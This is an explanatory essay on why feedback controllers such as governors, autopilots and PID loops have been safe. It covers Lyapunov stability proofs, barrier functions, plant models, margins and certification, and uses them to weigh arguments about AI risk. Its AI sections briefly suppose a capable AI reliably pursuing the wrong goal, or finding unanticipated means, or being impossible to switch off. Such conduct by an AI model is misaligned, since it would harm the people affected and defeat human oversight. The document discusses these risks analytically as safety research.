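# Stability proofs and safety certification as explanations of control-system safety

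## Feedback controllers, their safety record and the argument about AI

A feedback controller is a device or program that measures a system and acts on it to bring some quantity to a chosen value. Steam-engine governors were early examples. Controllers now regulate the temperature of houses, the altitude of airliners, the pressure in chemical plants and the power of nuclear reactors, and most of them run for years without anyone thinking about them. They also come up in arguments about artificial intelligence, because part of the worry about AI concerns machines that pursue goals, and controllers are a large class of such machines, with a largely safe record.

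The value of that record as evidence about AI depends on why controllers have been safe. One of several competing explanations is that their safety comes from mathematical proofs of stability, known models of the controlled system, limits on what the controller can do, and certification under engineering standards.

### Feedback, from thermostat to autopilot

A home heating system with a thermostat has all the basic parts of a feedback loop. The house is the plant, which is the engineering term for the thing being controlled. The temperature set on the dial is the setpoint. A sensor measures the air temperature, and the thermostat compares it with the setpoint. If the air is too cold, the thermostat switches on the furnace, which is the actuator, the part that does the physical work. The furnace warms the air, the sensor reading changes, and the cycle repeats. The system doesn't need a weather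 forecast, because if an open window cools the house, the sensor detects the drop and the furnace runs longer.

An autopilot holding an airliner at a set height works the same way but uses more numbers. Height alone is not enough, because an aircraft at the right height with its nose dropping will soon be too low. The autopilot works from the state, the list of numbers that determines how the plant will behave next: height, vertical speed, pitch angle, pitch rate and so on. A simple control law moves the elevator in proportion to the height error and adds a term for how fast the error is changing, so that the correction eases off before the aircraft overshoots. If the proportions are wrong or the response lags, each correction arrives late and adds to the oscillation it should damp, which can make an otherwise stable plant unstable.

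Plants differ in what happens when the controller does nothing. A house with the furnace off cools until it matches the air outside, and stays there. Even with the furnace stuck on, it warms only until it loses heat as fast as the furnace supplies it. A plant that settles by itself in this way is open-loop stable. A broomstick balanced upright on the palm is open-loop unstable. Stein (2003), the printed version of a 1989 lecture by the Honeywell control engineer Gunter Stein, analyzes the broomstick because rockets and some aircraft behave like it. If the mass sits at the top of a stick of length *L*, a small tilt grows as *e^(pt)*, where *p* = √(*g*/*L*) and *g* is the acceleration of gravity. The tilt doubles in about 0.4 seconds for a ten-foot stick and about 0.12 seconds for a one-foot stick, which is too fast for a human hand to correct.

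An aircraft is unstable in this way when its lift acts ahead of its centre of gravity, because pitching up then increases the lift, which pushes the nose up further. Stein likens flying the X-29, an experimental jet with forward-swept wings, to balancing the one-foot stick. By contrast, the airframe of the Airbus A320 airliner is not unstable, even though computers instead of cables link the pilot to the main control surfaces (an arrangement called fly-by-wire).

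### How good the record is

Aviation has the best statistics. Airbus's *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents 1958–2025* (2026) sorts Western-built jets with more than 40 seats into four generations, based partly on their level of automation, and gives a ten-year average of fatal accidents for each generation.

| Generation, with first year of service | Automation | Fatal accidents per million flights | Date of figure |
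|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (1952) | Early autopilots, dials and gauges | 2.45 | about 1981 |
| 2 (1964) | More elaborate autopilots and automatic throttles | 1.11 | about 2008 |
| 3 (1980) | Electronic displays, flight management computers, terrain warning | 0.14 | 2025 |
| 4 (1988) | Fly-by-wire with flight envelope protection | 0.04 | 2025 |

The last figure is one fatal accident in 25 million flights. Airbus has an interest in reporting a low rate, since its aircraft flew 79% of the generation 4 flights in 2025, but its main rival reports the same trend. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) lists 645 fatal accidents in 998 million departures since 1959, and a fatal accident rate 60% lower in the decade to 2025 than in the decade before. Both manufacturers leave out the Air India 787 that crashed in June 2025 and killed 260 people, because its cause was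 still unclassified when they published. IATA, the airlines' association, includes it and counted 8 fatal accidents and 394 deaths in 38.7 million flights in 2025, according to newmobility.news' *IATA Safety Report 2025* (2026).

Envelope protection is software that stops an aircraft from leaving its safe range of speeds and angles, whatever the pilot commands. Airbus' *Accident Rates* credits it with helping to cut fatal loss-of-control accidents by 91% between generations 3 and 4, and generation 4 aircraft had none in the last decade. The 91% figure comes closest to measuring a controller's effect on safety.

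The safety record of process plants is less well documented. The European Commission's *On the Implementation and Efficient Functioning of Directive 2012/18/EU* (2025) covers sites that hold large amounts of dangerous substances. The 11,059 sites counted in 2022 had reported 62 major accidents from 2019 to 2022, or roughly one a year for every 700 sites. (The Commission's own summary gives 22 major accidents a year, which fits only if near misses are included.) The true rate is probably higher, because member states can take two years to publish a report, and the count for 2022 was only 6, against 24 for 2021. Many of the sites are also warehouses or fuel depots, which have much less to control than a refinery.

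None of these figures is an accident rate for controllers. An airliner's rate covers the airframe, the crew, the backup computers, maintenance, air traffic control and the regulator, and Airbus itself credits regulation, training and safety culture alongside technology. One of the biggest gains came from equipment that does not steer the aircraft. Fatal crashes into terrain by aircraft still under control fell by 87% between generations 2 and 3, largely because of better navigation displays and a system that warns pilots of the ground ahead. Comparing generations can also mislead because the first two figures come from earlier decades, with different training and airspace. It would also be hard to learn much about autopilots from the three fatal accidents that Airbus counts for 2025: a collision with an army helicopter, an accident after an engine separated from the wing, and a runway excursion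 by a 32-year-old freighter.

Fatal accident rates can also make a controller look safer than it is, because they leave out failures that the crew recovers from without any deaths. For example, Boeing's list for 2025 includes a United Airlines 787 whose altitude fluctuated after the autopilot disconnected. One person was seriously injured, but the event doesn't affect the fatal accident rate because nobody died.

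### The argument and the reply

The argument from controllers to AI is that pursuing a goal is not dangerous in itself, because controllers pursue goals and have done so safely on a vast scale. In aviation alone, the jet fleet has logged nearly two billion flight hours since 1959. The reply is that controllers were safe because engineers proved them stable, had good models of their plants, limited what they could do and certified the result, and that none of this holds for general-purpose AI. General-purpose AI here means a learned model, such as a large language model, that people use for many tasks nobody listed in advance.

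This exchange is a reconstruction. Each person quoted below defends only part of it, often for their own purposes.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, comes nearest to the first side. Fortune (2023) reported his comparison of AI with jet engines, which did not exist in 1930 and "were eventually made incredibly reliable and safe". In an interview, TIME's *Yann LeCun*, he denied that intelligence brings any wish to take over, and proposed hard-wiring objectives into AI systems so that "by construction" they cannot produce an output that breaks the guardrails. His slides from April 2026 (LeCun (2026)) describe systems that search for actions to accomplish a task "subject to safety guardrails", using a world model to predict what each action would do. Brown University (2026), which hosted the talk, quotes his definition of a world model, which takes the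 current state and an imagined action and predicts the next state. A control engineer would call that a plant model. LeCun's position therefore fits poorly with the view that goal pursuit is harmless without further precautions, because he wants to build in two of the four things in the reply, models and limits.

On the other side, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said in the talk *AI: What If We Succeed?* that the field must become "much more like aviation, and nuclear power", industries with good safety records. In *Es ist Zeit, den CEO loszuwerden* (2026), an interview with the German newspaper Handelsblatt, he said that AI firms should have to prove their systems safe, but that "safe" is fairly easy to define for an aircraft and hard to define for AI. An oil and gas engineer makes a related comparison in *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* (2025), published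 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk. The engineer writes that a competently run US company might shut down a whole plant over a risk in the worst band that nobody can reduce even temporarily.

The part of the argument about proofs comes from control theorists. Perrier (2025), in *Out of Control*, objects that many methods for making AI safe give evidence under particular conditions and "lack formal proofs" beyond them. Perrier concludes that AI researchers should borrow the tools of control theory, which assumes that the tools can be made to fit. Shen (2025), in *The First Open-Source Framework for Learning Stability Certificate from Data*, says more bluntly that "a controller without a stability proof is regarded as unsafe". The usual proof rests on a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that falls until the system settles. But Shen, who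 runs a company that sells controller monitoring, also writes in the same introduction that most of today's controllers are "black boxes" whose stability neither designers nor operators can truly guarantee. If most working controllers lack a guarantee and their safety record is still good, proof cannot be what made most of them safe.

The reply has to establish two independent claims, that the four factors made controllers safe and that AI lacks those factors. Even if both are true, it follows only that the safety record of controllers gives no reassurance about AI. Showing that AI is dangerous would require a separate argument. When stated carefully, the original argument supports an equally limited conclusion. Thermostats and autopilots show that a machine can pursue a goal without doing harm, so goal pursuit alone is not sufficient for disaster. They do not show what happens when a far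 more capable machine pursues a goal by means it finds itself.

### Other explanations of the record

The safety record of feedback controllers may be due mostly to the plants, the systems they control. Stein notes that before aircraft had full-authority automatic controls, designers nearly always arranged wings and weight so that the aircraft was stable by itself. Boeing's designers told him they expected unstable fly-by-wire airliners only if the aircraft were supersonic. If the A320's electronic connections fail in cruise, the aircraft can keep flying and the crew can bring it down with a mechanical trim system, although a total failure just before an automatic landing could be catastrophic. If the plants do account for most of the safety, the record supports no conclusion about AI until someone identifies the plant when a language model writes software or sends messages, and establishes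 whether that plant is stable by itself.

Another possible explanation for the safety record is that controllers were too simple to do harm beyond what they directly controlled. A thermostat can turn a furnace on and off, but it cannot lock the windows, order more fuel or stop anyone from turning down the dial. Engineers did not have to design or check a limit to prevent these things, as they would with a mechanical stop on a valve. If this explanation is right, it weakens the original argument the most. A system that searches over sequences of actions, as LeCun's design would, could find ways to reach its goal that nobody anticipated, and the word "goal" would mean rather different things for that system and for a thermostat.

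The remaining rival explanation is that engineers learned from accidents. LeCun appears to believe this. A forum post, *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, quotes him predicting that AI will become safe by "iterative refinement", as cars and airplanes did, and that mistakes along the way may hurt some people without wiping out humanity. TIME's editors added a note to his remarks on airliners saying that the trial and error had killed thousands of passengers. Boeing counts more than 30,000 deaths aboard commercial jets since 1959. Engineers can learn this way only if accidents are small enough to survive and clear enough to investigate. LeCun's prediction assumes that AI accidents will be like that, which is what his critics dispute. Industries also don't always learn from accidents. *Safety Directorate Reflections*, from the oil and gas producers' association IOGP, reports that the most serious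 class of process-safety event was no less frequent in 2025 than in 2024, and that people still die from "repeat causes from known risks".

These explanations can all be partly true, and they overlap with the four factors. For instance, engineers wrote many of their standards after accidents, so certification may be one of the ways they learned.

### Three tests

The possible causes of control-system safety mostly appeared together, so no single comparison will show which explanation is right. But the answers to three questions can still support or weaken an explanation.

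If the safety record was already improving when engineers adopted a measure, that measure cannot be the whole cause of the improvement. Boeing dates "dramatic improvements" in fatal accident rates to the first decade of the jet age, and Airbus describes the aircraft of that period as limited by analogue electronics. Certification of flight software under DO-178C, or any earlier software standard, therefore cannot have produced that early fall in accident rates, though it may well have helped with later ones.

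The X-29 provides only limited evidence on whether controllers without the factor do worse. Its designers could not reach the stability margin that the military specification required, which measures how wrong the model can be before the controlled system becomes unstable. The aircraft flew under a special exemption and completed 374 test flights without incident. With no accidents in 374 flights, the true accident rate could still be as high as about 3 in 374, or 8,000 per million flights, at the usual 95% confidence. The rate for generation 4 airliners is 0.04 per million flights. Small fleets of unusual machines can show that a factor is not strictly necessary, but they provide very little evidence of how much risk it removes.

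Redundancy was present but insufficient in two crashes of Sweden's Gripen fighter, another unstable aircraft. The prototype that crashed on landing in 1989 had a triple digital control system and three analogue backups. According to the reports Stein cites, the hardware worked. The control laws became unstable when the control surfaces could not move as fast as the computer commanded. Engineers redesigned the laws, but a second Gripen crashed in 1993 for similar reasons. Redundancy did not help because every channel was carrying out the same flawed design.

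Chernobyl is harder to classify. The reactor had automatic shutdown circuits, but the operators disabled some of them on the night of the accident in April 1986. One could call the safeguard missing and blame the operators. Stein also blames the design, arguing that the safeguard existed but was too easy to remove. The reactor was open-loop unstable at low power, and a written rule forbade operators to keep it running there, but no hardware enforced the rule and the operators could turn the protection off.

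## How a Lyapunov proof works, and how many safe controllers had one

In control theory, stability is a property of a resting point, such as a pendulum balanced upright or a boiler at its set pressure. A resting point is stable if the system stays within any chosen distance of it, provided the system starts close enough. It is asymptotically stable if the system also eventually returns to it. A frictionless pendulum hanging straight down is stable but not asymptotically stable, because a tap sets it swinging forever. The region of attraction is the set of starting states from which the system returns to the resting point. For a marble released at rest in a bowl, the region includes every position inside the rim.

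A Lyapunov proof shows that a system is stable without solving its equations of motion. For most nonlinear systems, nobody can write down the solution to those equations, and a simulation covers only the starting states that someone thought to try. The Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov introduced the method in his 1892 thesis. It needs a function *V* of the system's state that meets three conditions, which *Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment et al., 2026) gives in their modern form: *V* is zero at the target, is positive everywhere else in the region under study, and falls along every path the system can take.

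The graph of a Lyapunov function *V* is a bowl with the target at the bottom, and the state can only move downhill. Mardavij Roozbehani, a researcher quoted by MIT News, gives the example of a swinging pendulum that loses energy, where the decay of the energy certifies that the pendulum will settle. The proof doesn't require solving the equations of motion, because the chain rule gives the rate at which *V* changes directly from those equations. If the conditions hold only near the target, the proof covers only the part of the bowl that fits inside that neighbourhood, and that part may be much smaller than the true region of attraction.

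### A pendulum worked through

Take a pendulum 1 metre long with its weight at the top and a motor at the pivot. Write θ for its tilt from upright, in radians, and ω for its angular speed. For small tilts it obeys

angular acceleration = 9.81θ + *u*

where 9.81 is gravity divided by the length and *u* is the acceleration that the motor adds. With the motor off, a small tilt doubles roughly every 0.22 seconds. The controller is

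*u* = −20θ − 6ω

The first term pushes the pendulum back towards upright and the second acts like friction. Putting the two equations together gives

angular acceleration = −10.19θ − 6ω

which is the equation of a weight on a spring with some friction. The motor has overcome gravity's outward push and left a net pull towards the upright position. The energy of that imaginary spring is therefore a natural candidate for *V*:

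*V* = ½(10.19θ² + ω²)

*V* is zero when the pendulum stands still and upright, and positive in every other state. Its rate of change is the sum of the rates of its two parts. The angle θ changes at the rate ω, so the first part changes at the rate 10.19θω. The second part changes at the rate of ω times the angular acceleration, and their product is −10.19θω − 6ω². The terms in θω cancel, so *V* changes at the rate −6ω².

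So *V* never rises, and the pendulum can't run away. But this does not yet show that it comes to rest upright. The rate −6ω² is zero whenever the speed is zero, which happens at the end of each swing, while the pendulum is still leaning. Yarbrough and colleagues call a Lyapunov function "weak" if it never rises but may pause like this.

An argument named after the American mathematician Joseph LaSalle proves that the pendulum still settles upright. *V* never rises and cannot go below zero, so it must level off, and the pendulum must approach some motion along which *V* stays constant. *V* stays constant only if the speed stays at zero, rather than just passing through zero at the end of a swing. If the speed stays at zero, the acceleration is zero too, and the equation of motion reduces to −10.19θ = 0, which holds only when the pendulum is upright. At any other angle, the pull starts the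 pendulum moving again and *V* falls further.

Adding θω to *V* avoids the need for LaSalle's argument. The new function is still positive away from the target, and it falls at the rate 10.19θ² + 6θω + 5ω², which is zero only when the pendulum is upright and at rest. The energy *V* is easier to guess, though, and it also gives useful bounds. If the pendulum is released at rest from 0.1 radians, a little under 6 degrees, *V* starts at 0.051 and cannot rise. The pendulum therefore never leans further than 0.1 radians to either side or moves faster than 0.32 radians per second.

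Engineers have quicker tests for a linear system like this one. Substituting a solution of the form *e^(st)* into the equation of motion gives *s*² + 6*s* + 10.19 = 0, whose roots are −3 ± 1.09*i*. Both have a negative real part, so any disturbance dies away, here by a factor of about 20 each second. For longer equations, engineers can use the Routh–Hurwitz criterion, from the late nineteenth century, to test stability from the coefficients without finding the roots. Every asymptotically stable linear system also has a quadratic Lyapunov function, which a computer finds by solving a set of linear equations.

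Nonlinear systems are harder. Yarbrough and colleagues note that no universal method exists for finding *V*, and that deciding whether even a simple class of nonlinear systems is asymptotically stable is NP-hard, meaning that no known method does it efficiently in every case. In their two-equation example, *x* changes at the rate −*x* + *xy* and *y* at the rate −*y*. The system always settles at zero, yet no polynomial works as a Lyapunov function for it, so they train a neural network to supply one. As Shen also points out, a failed search for *V* therefore proves nothing about the system.

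### Staying out of danger, and what a proof leaves out

A Lyapunov proof establishes where a system ends up, but it may establish little about the path the system takes to get there. For example, if a wall stands 0.2 radians from upright, a pendulum that in theory returns to upright could still hit the wall first.

A barrier function deals with this. It is a function *B* of the state that is positive inside the safe set, is zero on its edge, and never decreases when the state is on the edge, so the state cannot cross. (The exact condition is slightly stricter for awkwardly shaped functions.) For the pendulum, *B* = 0.204 − *V* works. Any state with *V* at most 0.204 has a tilt of at most 0.2 radians, and since *V* never rises, a pendulum that starts in this set stays in it. A barrier function can work even if the system never settles.

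The guarantee can be very conservative. An upright pendulum knocked to a speed of 0.64 radians per second is at the edge of the set, yet it would lean only about 0.08 radians before coming back. Roozbehani and colleagues, in the work that MIT News describes, apply the same reasoning to computer programs. The "danger zones" are states such as a division by zero, and the proof must show that they lie higher in the bowl than any state the program can start in.

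These proofs are all about a set of equations, which may not match the machine. The pendulum equations assume that the motor responds at once. If each correction arrived more than about 0.19 seconds late, the same controller would make the pendulum swing wider and wider. Each proof also covers a particular region of states. A real motor has a maximum torque, and if it could add at most 2 radians per second squared to the pendulum's angular acceleration, no control law could keep a pendulum that started at rest more than about 12 degrees from upright from falling.

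For the argument about AI, the most important omission is that none of Lyapunov's three conditions depends on whether the target is a good one. If an operator sets a chemical reactor's temperature above the point where its contents decompose, proving that the controller reaches and holds the setpoint proves that the reactor will reach a dangerous temperature. Much of the worry about AI is that a capable system will reliably pursue the wrong thing, which a stability proof would not rule out. A barrier function would help more, but only if somebody could write down the unsafe states.

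Some so-called stability certificates are also much weaker than proofs. Without a model of the aircraft, Shen looked for a Lyapunov function in the altitude record of a Scandinavian Airlines flight that met severe turbulence in 2024. For the normal part of the flight, the search produced a function *V* and a condition that lets *V* rise by at most 4.89 per unit of time. A function that may keep rising does not show that the system settles. The condition also comes from sampled moments of a single flight, so it does not cover other paths the aircraft could have taken.

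### A century of governors without proofs

One test of whether proofs of this kind make controllers safe is whether the controllers that came before them were dangerous. The steam-engine governor provides the longest test. Its two weighted arms spin with the engine and swing outwards as it speeds up, which closes the steam valve. Stuart Bennett's *A Brief History of Automatic Control* (1996) dates the governor's first use to early 1789, 79 years before James Clerk Maxwell's paper on the stability of governors and more than a century before Lyapunov's thesis. By 1868 England had more than 75,000 governors, according to *Control* (Åström and Kumar, 2014), which takes the figure from Bennett's earlier work.

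Instability was common in those years, and mostly it made engines run badly. Bennett finds reports from early in the nineteenth century of "hunting", in which the governor's weights swing in and out at a regular beat while the engine races and then slows. Bissell, in *A History of Automatic Control*, traces hunting to friction in the mechanism and lists it with two other faults of governors, slow response and a small lasting error in speed after the load changed. Neither historian mentions an accident caused by hunting in this period. That is weak evidence, since both were writing about the growth of control engineering and were not counting accidents. Still, engineers went on fitting governors by the thousand, which they are unlikely to have done if governors had usually wrecked engines.

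Maxwell's *On Governors* (1868) describes the fault first-hand. The engineer Fleeming Jenkin had built a governor with an adjustable strength. Turning up the strength made the regulation faster and faster, until "a dancing motion of the governor" set in and the main shaft began to jerk. Maxwell adds that such a motion grows only until it reaches the limits of the governor's travel. In the equations it would have kept growing, but the mechanical stops limited it to shaking the machine.

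Maxwell assumed small disturbances, which made the equations linear. Stability then required all the roots to have negative real parts, as in the pendulum test above. For Jenkin's governor, this led to a cubic equation and a single inequality, which suggested stabilizing the governor by adding enough viscous resistance, for instance by hanging its weight in a thick liquid. A more complicated governor that combined two designs led to a fifth-degree equation. Maxwell found two conditions that it had to meet but could not show that they were enough to guarantee stability, even though, as he wrote, "This compound governor has been constructed and used."

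The theory then took decades to reach the people who built controllers. Bennett writes that Maxwell's paper attracted little notice and that engineers began to absorb it only in the early twentieth century. According to Bissell, Lyapunov's approach was not widely known outside Russia until after the Second World War.

Autopilots came into service during that gap. Elmer Sperry and his son Lawrence demonstrated one in Paris in 1914. Elmer had based its corrective action on his intuition about how the system behaved. By the mid-1930s several airlines were using Sperry autopilots on long flights. Åström and Kumar report that theoretical work on flight dynamics was sound as early as 1911 but did not influence practical autopilot design until the mid-1950s, partly because engineers lacked the means to do the calculations.

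This history shows that people could build useful controllers without proofs. It is weaker evidence about safety, because flying in the 1930s was far more dangerous than it is now. The accident statistics for commercial jets begin in 1959, a few years after stability theory entered autopilot design. The timing therefore doesn't rule out stability analysis as a contributor to the jet age's safety improvement, as it does for the later software standards.

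### Industrial loops tuned by rule

Twentieth-century factories and refineries provide a larger body of evidence. Bennett writes that between 1909 and 1929, manufacturers designed most control devices without clearly understanding the dynamics of the plant or the device. This "was not a serious problem" for simple regulation, which was most of the work. One of the main ingredients of modern controllers was discovered by accident. John Ziegler of the Taylor Instrument Company recalled, in an interview quoted by Åström and Kumar, that someone tinkering with a pneumatic controller had left a restriction in a feedback line. The output showed a strange kick, so the company tried the device on machines that shredded rayon, where it gave "perfect control of the temperature".

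The kick was derivative action, the D in PID. A PID controller adds up three terms: one proportional to the present error, one to the accumulated past error (the integral), and one to the rate at which the error is changing (the derivative). The pendulum controller above has the proportional and derivative terms. The integral term removes the kind of lasting offset that Watt's governor had.

In 1942 Ziegler and a colleague, Nathaniel Nichols, published rules for choosing the three settings from simple experiments, without equations for the plant. In the best-known version, the engineer turns off the integral and derivative terms and raises the proportional gain until the loop oscillates steadily. For a full PID controller, the engineer then sets the gain to 60% of that value and calculates the other two settings from the period of the oscillation.

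PID controllers now run nearly all basic industrial loops. In *Increasing Customer Value of Industrial Control Performance Monitoring* (2002), Desborough and Miller report that a survey by their employer, Honeywell, found PID in about 97% of 11,600 controllers at 18 sites. *PID Tuning via Desired Step Response Curve Fitting* (2025) cites a 1989 Japanese survey that found a share of over 90%. According to *Model-Free PID Tuning by Step-Response Inspection* (2026), engineers still tune most loops by changing the setpoint, looking at the response and adjusting a gain by judgment.

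Desborough and Miller also classified the performance of 26,000 PID controllers across the process industries. They rated 16% excellent, 16% acceptable, 22% fair and 10% poor. The remaining 36% were not controlling anything much of the time, because an operator had switched them to manual or their output was stuck at a limit. Some of those loops were meant to be idle, such as a bypass used only at startup, but many were obsolete or could not run automatically without causing trouble.

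According to the same paper, a dynamic model of a single loop cost between $250 and $1,000 in engineering time, and models existed for "far less than one percent" of the processes under this kind of control. A Lyapunov proof for a particular loop starts from a model of that loop, so for nearly all of the roughly three million industrial controllers, nobody had the equations needed to write one.

Newer figures differ on how much has changed. Nash (2020), the president of a company that sells loop-monitoring software, analysed data from 116 plants and found that 14% of loops spent most of their time out of their normal mode. About 20% needed tuning (the two groups may overlap), and 25% had only fair settings. That would be a large improvement on the early 1990s, when a widely quoted consultant put the share of loops in manual at over 30%. But the 116 plants were customers that had bought software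 for finding bad loops, and are probably better than average. IEEE Control Systems Society (2019) puts the share of loops with satisfactory or optimal performance at only 40%. *The Future Internet of Things and Security of its Control Systems* (2016) repeats a worse estimate, that only a quarter of the loops in a typical plant improve the process and 30% make it more variable. Honeywell had monitoring services to sell and some reason to find poor performance.

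Whichever figures are right, they measure performance, and a sluggish or oscillating loop usually costs money long before it hurts anyone. They still count against the view that an unproved controller is unsafe. Process plants had many badly tuned loops and hardly any proofs, yet major accidents at the European sites were rare, so something else must have provided much of the protection.

A plant can run for weeks with a third of its control loops in manual only if most of those processes settle by themselves or drift slowly enough for an operator to correct them. Nash adds that operators tend to switch critical or dangerous loops to manual when they run near a limit, because people feel safer in control. Operators are not a perfect safeguard either. Desborough and Miller describe "alarm floods", in which so many alarms sound at once that nobody can find the cause, and cite an estimate that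 abnormal situations of this kind had cost the petrochemical industry more than $40 billion.

### Optimizers that ran ahead of their theory

Model predictive control is more ambitious and closer to the AI design that LeCun proposes. At each step, the controller uses a model of the plant to predict the effects of many possible sequences of moves. It picks the sequence that best meets its objective within the plant's limits, carries out the first move, measures the result and plans again.

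Such a controller can be unstable even with a perfect model. Each plan covers only a fixed time, so a plan can score well even if its bad consequences come soon afterward. The standard solution is to require each plan to end in a region where a simple controller is known to work, and to add a penalty based on how far the plan ends from the target. With the right penalty, the best plan's total penalty falls from one step to the next and serves as a Lyapunov function. David Mayne and colleagues brought these conditions together in a 2000 survey.

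By then refineries had been using the method for about two decades. Desborough and Miller, relying on a 1997 count, estimate that two to three thousand installations already existed worldwide. The industry had adopted thousands of optimizing controllers while theorists were still working out when they are stable.

However, these controllers ran under conditions that made their failures less dangerous. A predictive controller in a refinery usually moves the setpoints of PID loops, which do the actual regulating and keep working if the optimizer is off. Operators often turned it off. Desborough and Miller put the share of inoperative predictive controllers as high as 30%, and say that operators had in effect disabled a similar number by clamping the limits on their moves. Plants seldom used the method during startup and shutdown, when conditions are furthest from normal. These installations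 are evidence that an optimizer without a stability proof can be safe when it sits on top of simpler loops and people can overrule it, but that evidence doesn't extend to an optimizer that acts directly on an unstable plant or one that nobody can switch off.

### Where engineers could not do without theory

A Lyapunov function is only one way to analyse stability, so the case against proofs is easy to overstate. In the late 1920s Harold Black, an engineer at Bell Labs, was trying to use feedback to remove distortion from telephone amplifiers. The amplifiers were prone to "singing", the electrical equivalent of a hunting governor. His colleague Harry Nyquist solved the problem in 1932 by following a sine wave once around the loop. Roughly, if a wave can come back in step with itself and at least as strong as it left, the loop may sustain or amplify it. Nyquist turned this idea into an exact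 test. Hendrik Bode, also at Bell Labs, then defined two stability margins, which measure how much the gain can change and how much extra lag the loop can take before it becomes unstable.

An engineer who checks these margins has analysed stability, even without writing down a function *V*. Bissell notes that Nyquist's test can use measured responses instead of equations for the plant, so a missing model is weaker evidence that no one did the analysis. The Ziegler–Nichols experiment is similar but cruder. It finds the edge of stability on the real plant and then backs away from it.

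Theory can also explain why so many simple loops work without anyone analyzing each one. Suppose a tank's temperature responds to its heater with a single lag, and the controller has only proportional and integral terms. A short calculation shows that the closed loop is stable for every positive value of the two gains, whatever the size of the tank or the strength of the heater. Real loops have delays and sticky valves, so the guarantee fails at high gains, but an engineer who keeps the gains modest will rarely have trouble.

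The informal approach failed when systems became more complicated. Bennett writes that engineers between the wars were puzzled that a controller could work well in one application and be useless in another, and that replacing a single part could make a steady system unstable. Power companies with large generator networks needed a more systematic method. Åström and Kumar say that turbine designers widely used the stability results Ivan Vyshnegradskii published in Russia in the 1870s.

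High-performance aircraft are the strongest example. The Wright brothers deliberately built an unstable aircraft and relied on the pilot to balance it. Theory became necessary when the instability was too fast for a person to correct. A pilot cannot learn to balance an aircraft like the X-29, and designers cannot tune its controller by raising the gain in flight until the aircraft oscillates. They have to calculate the stability margins beforehand, as the X-29's designers did.

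## Plant models, their errors and the margins that cover them

Designers need a model of the aircraft to calculate a stability margin before the first flight. They usually derive the form of the equations from physics, then measure the numbers that go in them. For the upright pendulum, Newton's laws give an outward acceleration of *g*/*L* per radian of tilt, and a tape measure gives the length *L*.

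Modeling an aircraft takes far more measurement. Dydek's *Guaranteed Margins and Performance for an Adaptive Flight Control System* (2007) models the X-15, a rocket plane that flew from 1959 to 1968, using equations of motion that apply to any rigid aircraft and coefficients specific to the X-15. These coefficients describe, for example, how strongly the tail surfaces pitch the nose, and they change with speed and with the angle at which the wing meets the air. In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky took the coefficients from flight recordings, wind-tunnel tests and theoretical calculations. Their model still leaves things out, such as the time the gyroscopes take to respond.

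Some errors appear only on real hardware. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) describes how engineers connected a new flight controller to a full-size mock-up of the X-15's controls, with real cables, linkages and actuators. They had already studied the design on computers and flown a similar one in an F-101 fighter. But the X-15's linkages had much more slack than the F-101's, and the controller drove its servos faster than the surface actuators could follow, which shook the pilot's stick. The engineers fixed this by slowing the servos.

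### What a margin covers

The stability proof for the pendulum assumed a length of 1 metre. Suppose the controller stays the same, *u* = −20θ − 6ω, but the true length is *L*. The equation of motion becomes

angular acceleration = (9.81/*L* − 20)θ − 6ω

The pendulum returns to upright only if the bracket is negative, which requires *L* to be more than 0.49 metres. At 0.4 metres, gravity pushes outwards with a strength of 24.5 per radian and the controller pushes back with only 20, so the pendulum falls over. This doesn't contradict the proof, which is correct for a pendulum of a different length.

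Whether the dangerous error is a pendulum longer or shorter than the model assumes depends on what the controller sets. Here it sets the acceleration that the motor adds. If it set the motor's torque instead, the same command would accelerate a longer pendulum less, and the controller would fail on pendulums longer than about 2.04 metres.

One remedy is to prove stability for a range of models. The function ½((20 − 9.81/*L*)θ² + ω²) is a valid energy that falls at the rate 6ω² for every length above 0.49 metres. An engineer who knows only that the length is between 0.8 and 1.2 metres can therefore prove that the pendulum settles.

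Bode's gain and phase margins similarly allow for errors missing from the equations. The gain margin of the 1-metre pendulum allows the motor to lose about half its strength. The phase margin is the tolerable lag, as a fraction of a cycle, at the frequency where a wave goes around the loop and returns as strong as it left. For this pendulum, that frequency is 5.2 radians per second and the phase margin is about 57 degrees, which corresponds to the delay limit of 0.19 seconds.

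Making a controller more tolerant of one error often makes it less tolerant of another. If the engineer quadruples both gains, the controller can balance a pendulum as short as 0.12 metres, but it tolerates a delay of only 0.06 seconds. The delay tolerance is this small even though the phase margin rises to 82 degrees, because the loop's frequency is higher and each degree of lag corresponds to less time. Anyone who looked only at the phase margin would think the loop had become safer.

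Models tend to be good at low frequencies and poor at high ones, where structures bend, valves lag and air takes time to move. Engineers therefore often keep the bandwidth low, meaning that the controller reacts only to fairly slow changes. A controller that barely responds at high frequencies can do little harm there, however the plant behaves. It also corrects errors more slowly, which is usually acceptable in a refinery but not in an unstable aircraft.

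### Bode's integral and the X-29

Bode also found a limit on what any feedback controller can achieve. The limit concerns the sensitivity *S*, which compares the effect of a disturbance with feedback on to its effect with feedback off, at each frequency ω. Where *S* is below 1, feedback helps. Where it is above 1, feedback makes matters worse. Bode's integral, in the form Stein uses, is

∫₀^∞ ln|*S*(*j*ω)| dω = π × (sum of the growth rates of the unstable modes)

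When the plant and controller are each stable by themselves, the right-hand side is zero, so any improvement at some frequencies comes with an equal deterioration at others, measured on a logarithmic scale. For an unstable plant it is positive, so the deterioration exceeds the improvement. Stein compares the designer to someone digging a ditch, who can move the dirt but not get rid of it. The result holds for every controller that stabilizes the plant, provided the plant and controller both stop responding at high enough frequencies.

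In theory, a designer could spread the unavoidable increase in sensitivity thinly over an infinite range of frequencies. Stein objects that this would require the loop to behave precisely at frequencies where nobody knows how the plant behaves. He therefore counts only the available bandwidth, the range over which the real loop stays close to its model. This range depends on the hardware, and no control law can widen it.

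In the simplest case, the controller keeps the sensitivity *S* as low as possible across the whole available bandwidth. *S* is then *e*^(π*p*/Ω), where *p* is the growth rate of the unstable mode and Ω is the available bandwidth. Stein puts the bandwidth of a person balancing a stick at 10 to 15 radians per second. At 12.5 radians per second, *S* is about 1.6 for a ten-foot stick, 2.2 for the 1-metre pendulum and 4.2 for a one-foot stick. When *S* is 4.2, an error of about a quarter in the loop's response, at the wrong frequency, is enough to make the loop unstable.

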